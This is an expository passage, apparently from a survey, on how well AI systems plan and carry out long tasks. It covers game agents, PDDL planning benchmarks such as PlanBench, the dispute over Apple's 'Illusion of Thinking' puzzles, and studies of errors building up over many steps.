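The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of learning to act over many steps without reward. The player has to climb ladders, jump across gaps and avoid a rolling skull to reach the first key, and earns no points before then. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent scored zero.

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It repeatedly picks one, reloads a saved copy of the game at that point, takes random actions, and adds any new situations to the archive. Once it finds a successful route, it trains a policy to follow that route even when the game varies slightly. Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, nearly four times the previous best. The archived situations work like the checkpoints in the earlier 20-step example. Reloading is mostly impossible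 outside a simulator, but the team later built a version that learned to return to archived situations by playing.

In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, getting a diamond takes a long series of tasks. A player needs wood for the first tools, then stone, then iron for a pickaxe hard enough to mine diamonds. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, was the first system to do this from scratch without human examples. It learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. These sequences are only 15 steps long, while an episode can last tens of thousands, so DreamerV3 relies on its value estimate to account for later rewards. The agent also received a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, so people had already divided the task into stages.

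Dreamer 4, from later in 2025, learned from recordings of Minecraft without playing the game during training. It obtained diamonds, which took more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. This low success rate suggests that recordings and a learned model do not yet replace practice in the real game. Learning from recordings matters outside games because companies often have records of past work but no simulator to practise in.

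### Hidden information and negotiation

AlphaZero and MuZero chose moves in board games where both players see the whole position. In many real tasks, the right action depends on what other people know and intend. This is also true in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players negotiate in private, promise each other support, and then reveal their moves at the same time.

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, used a language model to write messages and a separate planning component to predict the other players' moves and choose its own. The planned moves guided the messages. Cicero finished in the top 10% of players in an online league, but its creator described its play as human-level, not superhuman, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Although the game involves alliances, Cicero provides limited evidence about long-horizon planning. Its developers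 acknowledged that it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

Stratego tests planning in long games with hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. A game can last up to 2,000 moves, according to Root.cz's *AI poráží nejlepšího hráče hry stratego*, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepMind's DeepNash, which reached expert level through self-play without search. DeepNash came third on the Gravon online platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

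Ataraxos, a newer system, plays better than the best humans. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained one network to choose moves and predict results, and another, the *belief network*, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to sample several likely arrangements of those pieces and simulates how its candidate moves would play out under each one. It then raises the probability of choosing the moves that led to better positions. In 2025 it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

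Ataraxos brings back search, which DeepNash lacked, but that doesn't prove the lack of search kept DeepNash from becoming superhuman. Sokota and colleagues also changed the learning method, mainly by making large updates early in training and smaller ones later, and wrote a much faster simulator. Root.cz, relaying a report by Ars Technica, gives an estimated training cost of $8,000 for Ataraxos and $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, which played 34 times as many practice games. Because the two systems differ in so many ways, the match results can't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

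### Beating a superhuman player with bad moves

A program that usually beats strong opponents can still choose badly in some positions. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that, like AlphaZero, combines a network with tree search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo, and these won over 97% of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings.

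The attacking programs were not good at Go overall. In their most effective attack, they got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to win with it unaided.

Search probably helps less here than hoped because it relies on the same network. If the network rates the ring as safe, it assigns a low probability to moves that would rescue the ring and a high value to positions where the ring can no longer be saved. A player who counted the ring's remaining free points would see the problem, but such positions may be too rare in ordinary self-play for the network to learn this.

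KataGo's developers trained it on the attacks, but Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: training on positions constructed by hand, repeatedly training attacker and defender against each other, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with further variants of the ring.

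These experiments make the other match records harder to interpret. Twenty-nine human teams beat OpenAI Five, winning a total of 42 games. AlphaStar trained against agents designed to exploit weaknesses in its main agents, which should have made it more robust. However, it played humans under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that this did not measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. Niemeijer had three weeks to study Ataraxos, which could not adapt to him, but twenty games against one person are a much weaker test than games against a program trained only to exploit its weaknesses.

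Gaps can also appear without an opponent looking for them. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports a study of Nim, a children's game in which players take turns removing matches from heaps. Mathematicians know the best move in every position, and the study concluded that learning patterns is not enough to master the game. For example, if the player who takes the last match wins, the player to move from heaps of 1, 2 and 3 loses against correct play, but can win if the largest heap has one more match. Such similar positions with opposite outcomes are a problem for a network that judges new positions by their similarity to old ones. Nim games are short, so their length does not explain the difficulty.

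### What games can tell us about other tasks

Games allow far more practice than most work does. Ataraxos, one of the cheaper systems, played 163 million practice games. The same number of one-hour rehearsals of a real task would take about 18,600 years of continuous work. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Berner and colleagues expect their method to work in any two-team contest if developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. Few businesses could meet either condition for a database migration, because each company's software is different and the important failures come from parts nobody thought to model.

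The systems also learned one fixed set of rules at a time. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game. Dota 2 did change during OpenAI's project, because its publisher kept releasing new versions. The developers had to adapt the network and train it further more than twenty times in ten months, including once eight days before the match against OG. A second agent, trained from scratch on the final version, won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five and took about a fifth of the computing power to train.

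A game also has an exact definition of success. All of AlphaZero's value estimates ultimately depend on the game result, z in its training formula, which is always available and correct. Somebody planning a migration has to weigh cost against lost sales and the risk of corrupted records, and may learn only months later that they judged these trade-offs badly. Even in games with a clear ending, people still had to specify a lot, including DreamerV3's milestones and OpenAI Five's extra rewards.

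Within these limits, there is strong evidence that AI systems can learn to act over long horizons. OpenAI Five improved when its training took into account consequences thousands of decisions away, and AlphaZero played better when it had more time to compare possible sequences of moves. This was possible mostly because the systems had practised the game itself, whereas a language model often has to attempt a long task it has never practised.

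## Tests on formal planning problems

To test whether a language model can plan without practice, researchers can write a new problem in the formal notation PDDL and ask the model for a complete plan. The problem includes every rule and every relevant fact, so the model only has to work out which actions to take and in what order. A simple program can then check the plan.

### A Blocksworld problem and its validator

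In Blocksworld, the best-known of these tests, a hand moves blocks one at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a blue block is on an orange block, a red block is next to them on the table, and the goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. In PDDL, the problem looks like this:

```
(:objects blue orange red)
(:init (on blue orange) (on-table orange) (on-table red)
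       (clear blue) (clear red) (hand-empty))
(:goal (on orange blue))
```

The rules are in a separate *domain file*, which gives the conditions and effects of each action. Blocksworld has four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down on the table, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it from another block. The rule for unstacking is:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
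  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y) (not (on ?x ?y))
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

Here ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks. Before the action, x must be on y, x must be clear (with nothing on top), and the hand must be empty. Afterwards, the hand holds x, y is clear, and the three facts marked "not" are no longer true.

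Four actions solve the problem: unstack blue from orange, put blue down, pick up orange, and stack orange on blue. A *validator* checks this plan by keeping a list of true facts, beginning with those under "init". For each action, it confirms that the conditions are on the list, then removes and adds facts as the rule specifies. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is on the list. If the plan had begun by picking up the orange block, it would have failed because the orange block is not clear. One impossible action makes the whole plan invalid, so the model cannot recover from an error after giving its answer.

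The validator accepts any plan that works, even if it includes unnecessary actions. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives an example where GPT-4's plan counts as correct even though it uses six actions for a problem that needs only four. The plan is longer because GPT-4 moves a block it could have left alone.

### Why researchers disguise the names

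Words like "stack" and "block" give a language model information beyond the formal rules. Its training text describes people picking things up and may well include solved Blocksworld problems, so a correct plan could come partly from memory. PlanBench therefore includes versions with disguised names. In Mystery Blocksworld, "unstack" becomes "feast", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and a block on top of another "craves" it. Another version uses random strings, so "unstack" might become "wio5amhq7814n006". Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the conditions and effects of each action.

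Some language models solve fewer planning problems when the names in them are replaced. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 small Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. It solved 27 with the original names and 16 with every name replaced. The rules and the shortest plans stayed the same, so the names probably account for most of the drop, although 40 problems leave considerable room for chance.

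### From GPT-4 to o1

PlanBench's main test has 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks and a shortest plan of 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them, and an earlier model, InstructGPT-3, solved 6.8%. GPT-4 did better at checking plans it was given, getting 58.6% of those questions right, but it correctly predicted the state a series of actions would lead to only 31.8% of the time.

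Progress over the next two years was slow. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems. No ordinary model solved even 5% of the Mystery versions. GPT-4 solved only 10% of these even when the prompt included a key for translating the strange terms back into blocks, so it had trouble combining the translation with the planning.

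o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did far better. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random strings. However, it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had undisguised names but needed at least 20 steps.

The number of steps alone cannot explain this last result. If the small problems took eight steps on average, a success rate of 97.8% implies an accuracy of about 99.7% per step. At that accuracy, a 40-step plan would still succeed about 89% of the time, so o1-preview must have made more errors per step on problems with more blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that a cap on the length of its reasoning might also have lowered its scores.

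The o1-preview model also attempted 100 problems with impossible goals, such as having block C on D and D on C at the same time. It recognised 27 of these as unsolvable and gave a full plan for 54. Running it cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 standard problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

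### Pairing a model with a verifier

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which created PlanBench, argued that ordinary language models answer by "approximate retrieval", producing text like the solutions they have seen without working out what each action would do. Their collapse on disguised problems fits this view. The group accepted that o1 was a new kind of system that did some approximate reasoning, but pointed out that its gains did not carry over to longer problems and that its plans were not guaranteed to be correct.

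The group's proposed remedy, *LLM-Modulo*, pairs the model with an external verifier that checks each plan the model proposes. If a plan fails, the system sends the model feedback for another attempt. The system returns a plan to the user only if it passes.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) paired o1-preview with a verifier that rejects bad plans. On the 110 larger Blocksworld problems, the model's success rate rose from about 24% to 98.2% within seven rounds, while the cost rose from $52 to $139. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the success rate rose from 12.7% to 43.6%, at nearly five times the cost. The method still depends on the model producing a good plan, and the smaller o1-mini improved only from 0.9% to 10% on the Blocksworld problems.

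The guarantee also depends on the problem description. If someone leaves a service that still reads the old data out of the PDDL description of the database migration, a verifier will approve a plan that deletes the data too early. But when the description is correct, the results support the group's proposal and show that a model with a low success rate on first attempts can still be a useful part of a planning system.

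Other researchers rely more on conventional software. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write one Python program per domain to choose the next action in any problem in that domain. The surrounding software allowed only actions whose preconditions were met, so any plan that reached the goal was valid. The programs solved more competition problems than classical planners with the same time and memory. In some domains, they did as well or better when the model saw meaningless symbols instead of familiar words, which is evidence against the idea that language models can plan only when the words are familiar.

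Combining language models with symbolic methods can help smaller models solve disguised problems. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models planning directly solved none of the disguised Blocksworld problems in its tests. A system that combined Qwen3-32B with symbolic methods solved 74.0% of the Mystery problems and 78.7% of those with random names.

### Frontier models against classical planners

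By 2026 the best language models could, without a verifier, compete with classical planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some were far larger than anything in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or write a program to search for a solution. A standard validator, VAL, checked the plans. The models were compared with three classical planners, each of which had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The best of these, Scorpion Maidu, had won the International Planning Competition's track for finding good plans.

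Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 234. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all names with random strings and ran the models again.

| Domain and task | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5, plain / disguised | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain / disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
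| Floortile: paint a floor pattern with robots | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic: take passengers to their floors by lift | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers: coordinate vehicles exploring a planet | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
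| Total out of 360 | 234 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

Gemini's lead depends on the choice of domains. It won in four and lost in four, and without Childsnack it would have trailed Scorpion Maidu by 201 tasks to 211. With the best of the three classical planners chosen for each domain in hindsight, the classical total would have been 253 tasks. It is therefore safer to call the two approaches comparable on this set than to call the language model better. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

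Language models did especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Spanner and Childsnack. Long plans were not always a problem. Gemini solved 36 tasks in Miconic, where LAMA, another of the classical planners, needed up to 1,438 steps. Gemini solved fewer tasks, 25, in Floortile, where LAMA needed at most 62 steps for the tasks it could solve.

GPT-5 produced the longest valid plan by a language model, 1,729 steps in Miconic. In this domain, a lift can serve passengers one at a time with four actions each: go to the passenger's floor, let them in, go to their destination and let them out. For 470 passengers, the largest number in any task, this takes at most 1,880 actions. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a long plan can follow from a simple rule, so the result is better evidence of careful execution than of foresight. In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning shows that it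 often used the simple method described earlier, which starts by putting every block on the table.

With the names disguised, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Gemini's reasoning shows that it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their rules even when the names were disguised, so remembered solutions may have helped it there. With disguised names, the number of tasks it solved in these domains fell from 104 to 97. In the other four domains, which it never recognised, the number fell only from 141 to 134. Memory of known domains therefore can't explain most of its success on disguised tasks. These small differences may be partly chance, since each model had only one attempt per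 task and Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with disguised names than with the original ones. Domains with newly invented rules would be a harder test of generality, because renaming leaves the rules of a public domain unchanged.

The classical planners used far less computing power. They ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy use at several orders of magnitude. When a correct PDDL description already exists, a classical planner is usually the sensible choice. The language models' results matter mainly because these general-purpose models can also work on problems that nobody has formalised.

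### One planning ability or two

ACPBench-Hard tests eight parts of planning separately, so its results can show which parts a model performs poorly on, unlike a score for complete plans. It has 1,040 questions about planning problems in 13 domains. Some questions are about single steps, such as what state an action leads to or whether a given plan works. Others require considering all possible futures, such as whether a state can be reached or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point (*landmarks*).

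Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, examined whether one underlying ability could account for the models' answers. They compared several statistical models of the kind used to analyse school exams. The one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity gave each AI model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

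P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a model's first ability exceeds the difficulty by 3 and its second falls short by 2. The model's chance of a correct answer is σ(3) × σ(−2) ≈ 0.95 × 0.12, or about 11%. If the abilities could offset each other, the chance would be σ(3 − 2), or about 73%.

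Huang and colleagues call the first ability *operational reasoning*: determining whether an action is possible and what it changes. The second, *structural enumeration*, is determining what is reachable and what every plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely changed structural enumeration. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 93% of questions about whether a plan works and 76% of those about the next state. It correctly answered 57% of questions about whether a state is reachable and 7% of those about whether an action can ever become possible.

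To find the cause, the researchers gave this model a complete, verified list of the reachable states, and its score on state reachability rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because the program misrepresented the problem. This suggests that the model is better at using such a list than at making one. But the supplied information did not help with landmarks and barely helped with judging whether an action can become possible, so difficulty in listing states explains only part of the weakness.

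The distinction matters for long tasks because an allowed step can still make the goal unreachable. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. A model that only checks whether each push is allowed would not rule out that move. o1-preview seems to have failed in a similar way, since it often produced plans for impossible goals instead of identifying them as impossible.

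The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Huang and colleagues did not test frontier systems such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, and they acknowledge that structural enumeration might improve at larger scales. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results don't show whether it does, because in many of the tasks it was given, a model can build a valid plan by repeating a safe routine.

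### Shortest plans, hidden facts and changing conditions

These tests provide strong evidence that frontier models can find valid plans, some of them hundreds of steps long, when given a complete and correct description of the problem. Corrêa and colleagues did not ask for the shortest plans, and they consider classical planners still far better at finding them. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) argues that counting solved tasks can hide how good the plans are. For example, Gemini's usual method in Blocksworld can move many blocks that didn't need to move. A similar plan for a database migration might be valid but very wasteful, copying all the records again after every failed check.

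Whoever writes a PDDL problem also decides in advance which facts matter. In the migration, the unmapped service would be missing from the file. Finding such facts is a large part of many real tasks, and a later section covers agents that must use tools to find them.

PlanBench tests planning under changing conditions by interrupting a plan, moving a block and requiring a new plan from there. GPT-4 succeeded in 48.1% of cases, but the prompt told it exactly what had changed. During a real migration, an agent would have to notice the change itself, often from an indirect sign such as a slower query.

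## Tests of carrying out a known plan

A system can know how to do every step of a long task and still fail because it makes a mistake along the way. If its plan contains one impossible action, a validator rejects the plan without showing whether the system chose badly or made a copying error. This distinction became central to a public dispute in June 2025 about how well reasoning models reason.

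### Apple's four puzzles

The dispute began with an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N discs to another peg, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
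| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for three pairs, then roughly in proportion to N |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Roughly in proportion to N |

The main experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

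On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. As puzzles approached the size at which these models failed, the models started to write less reasoning, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale.

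The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves because the largest disc can't move until all the others are on the spare peg, and the others then have to move again to get on top of it. A puzzle with N discs therefore takes twice as many moves as one with N − 1 discs, plus one, which comes to 255 moves for eight discs. Yet the player never has to compare alternatives. One method is to alternate between moving the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed cycle and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. The player only has to know which direction the cycle runs and keep track of the discs.

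A small, constant error rate per move would produce a sudden collapse in such a puzzle. Under the pᵗ formula, a model that gets 99% of moves right would solve 53% of puzzles with six discs, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. The model could still be using the correct method at eight discs and fail most of the time, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves it can get wrong.

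The formula does not explain the results in River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It failed River Crossing with three pairs, typically after about four of the 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers saw this as a further weakness in reasoning, but it also suggests that the models had not been failing for lack of a plan. The same experiment with Checker Jumping is harder to interpret because the prompt told the model to try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to do the search itself.

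### The replies to Apple

The most widely shared reply, a short comment titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argued that the apparent failures of reasoning in the experiments were due to practical limits. Alex Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection was that long solutions do not fit into a model's answer. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for solutions with up to 12 discs. But an eight-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain failures at that size. The corrected version of the Comment accepts this and suggests instead that models choose to stop early, citing one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long".

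Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end. With eight discs, it came at around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that only stopped early would have produced a correct but incomplete list of moves, so early stopping can't explain these failures.

Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple's team had tested such cases and counted them as failures. In the revised paper, they dropped these cases and noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

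Lawsen also asked four models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They mostly succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable figures. The models could therefore state a general method, perhaps from memory, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. The test didn't measure whether they could carry out the method themselves, because a computer would run the program.

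Whether this should count as success depends on what the test is for. Shojaee and colleagues compare it to a student using software in a mathematics exam, who gets the right answer but shows no understanding. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, reproduced some of Apple's results before replying in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. According to The Decoder, he asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when real products give it tools such as a code interpreter. He also thinks a model shows good judgement when it looks for a shortcut after being asked to write out thousands of moves.

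Allowing tools can make a large difference to scores. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 44 kinds of algorithmic task and left out any problem whose solution would not fit into the model's answer. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5-nano by 43.95%. For an agent doing real tasks, the score with tools is usually more relevant, but some steps require judgement and can't be handed to a program.

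The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called the Comment a joke filled with errors, not a serious rebuttal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post by Lawsen about intending "obvious satire" and realising that "I'd messed up". The corrected Comment identifies two mistakes in the first version. It assumed that models write out the complete list of moves at every step of their reasoning, and its formulas used ten tokens per move where the text gave five.

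The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus treated this as a vindication of Apple. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he writes that the Apple paper's conclusion still looks basically correct, because language models do well on familiar problems and are unreliable on others. But the objection about River Crossing is mathematically correct, whatever Lawsen intended. The objection about output limits does fail, but because the models made mistakes even on puzzles that fit easily within those limits.

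### Random choice and shorter answers

Other critics blamed *sampling*. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a long list of moves offers many chances for an unlucky pick. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at *temperature* zero, which always picks the most probable token. The model still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. It failed at eight discs, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with random picks.

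This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but not execution errors, because a model that loses track of a disc can assign the highest probability to the wrong move.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had just reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more discs. The copies mostly made legal moves, but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

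These results are further evidence against the objection about output length. But they can't separate planning from execution, because each new request gave the model a half-finished puzzle and it had to work out where it was in the solution. The team also tested only one model, with ten attempts at each size.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs once the tests included only solvable puzzles. It also had little trouble with the smallest boat, which holds two people and can take at most three pairs across. The hardest case, five pairs with a three-person boat, has very few valid solutions.

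The 100-pair result is less impressive than it looks because the boat in those puzzles holds four, so one pair can stay in it and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings and never separates anyone from their agent. As with the lift problems in the previous section, a long solution can come from repeating a simple routine. With five pairs and a boat for three, two pairs don't fit in the boat, so this routine doesn't work and the model has to find a less obvious solution.

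### Giving the model the plan

Sinha and colleagues' test requires no planning from the model, whereas Shojaee and colleagues left part of the planning to it. At the start, the model receives a dictionary that gives a whole number between −99 and 99 for each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total, which starts at zero. The sequence of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires.

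In one of the dictionaries, "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64. The table below shows how three turns might go, and its last column shows what happens if the model makes a mistake in the second.

| Turn | Word | Number | Correct total | Total after a mistake in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 0 + 88 = 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 88 − 31 = 57 | 47 (wrong) |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | 57 − 64 = −7 | 47 − 64 = −17 |

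In the last column, the third turn counts as correct for step accuracy because the model subtracted 64 from the total it had. The task as a whole still fails because −17 is the wrong total.

Sinha and colleagues first ran the test on two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy therefore averaged at most 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

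Models struggled to combine the parts of the task. Over many turns, they were almost perfect at looking up words and at adding pairs of numbers. When given the numbers and asked only to keep the running total, they did better than on the full task, but their accuracy still fell slowly. They made many more errors when they had to keep the total and look up words together.

Larger models lasted considerably longer, even when smaller ones did just as well on the first turn. Having a smaller model answer each turn many times and taking the most common answer helped only a little.

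### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was lower in the hundredth turn than in the first. They considered two explanations: the growing text might be harder to handle whatever it contained, or the model's own earlier mistakes might cause new ones.

To separate the effect of text length from the effect of past errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, choosing what share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. In the smaller models, accuracy fell below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, so length had an effect. But accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong answers. The researchers call this effect of past errors *self-conditioning*.

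Larger models had less trouble with length but not with past errors. Three of the largest open models, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they made more errors as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a by-product of training models to predict how a text continues. This training helps a model imitate correct examples in its prompt, but it also makes another wrong total more likely after a series of them.

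Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models used the written reasoning they had acquired through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them favor the correct result over a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so they approached each turn afresh.

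When prompted to reason step by step, Gemma3 models wrote out their steps but still made more errors after a history that contained wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues caution that this version of the test is hard to set up, because they had to invent faulty reasoning to go with the wrong answers.

They also tried two simpler remedies. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context window. Qwen3's reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better. This suits the task because the model needs only the latest total, but in the database migration an early remark may matter at the end.

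The evidence for self-conditioning in more realistic settings is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs by language-model agents and looked for cases where an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of simulated household tasks. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it, so these figures, unlike the experiment with planted errors, do not isolate the effect of self-conditioning.

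### How many steps in one answer

The researchers then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models handled no more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, handled more than 100.

GPT-5 did best with 2,176 steps, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432, Grok 4 with 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 120. If errors are equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made about one error in every 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in every 1,900. These models all date from 2025, so the figures don't show the limits of current systems.

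Adding up a list also has a weakness as a test of long sequences. The order doesn't matter, so a network could in principle learn to add many of the numbers at the same time. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with models multiplying 2 × 2 matrices (small grids of numbers), where the order matters and no such shortcut is known. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they did much better with it, as they had with sums.

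### Telling execution errors from bad plans

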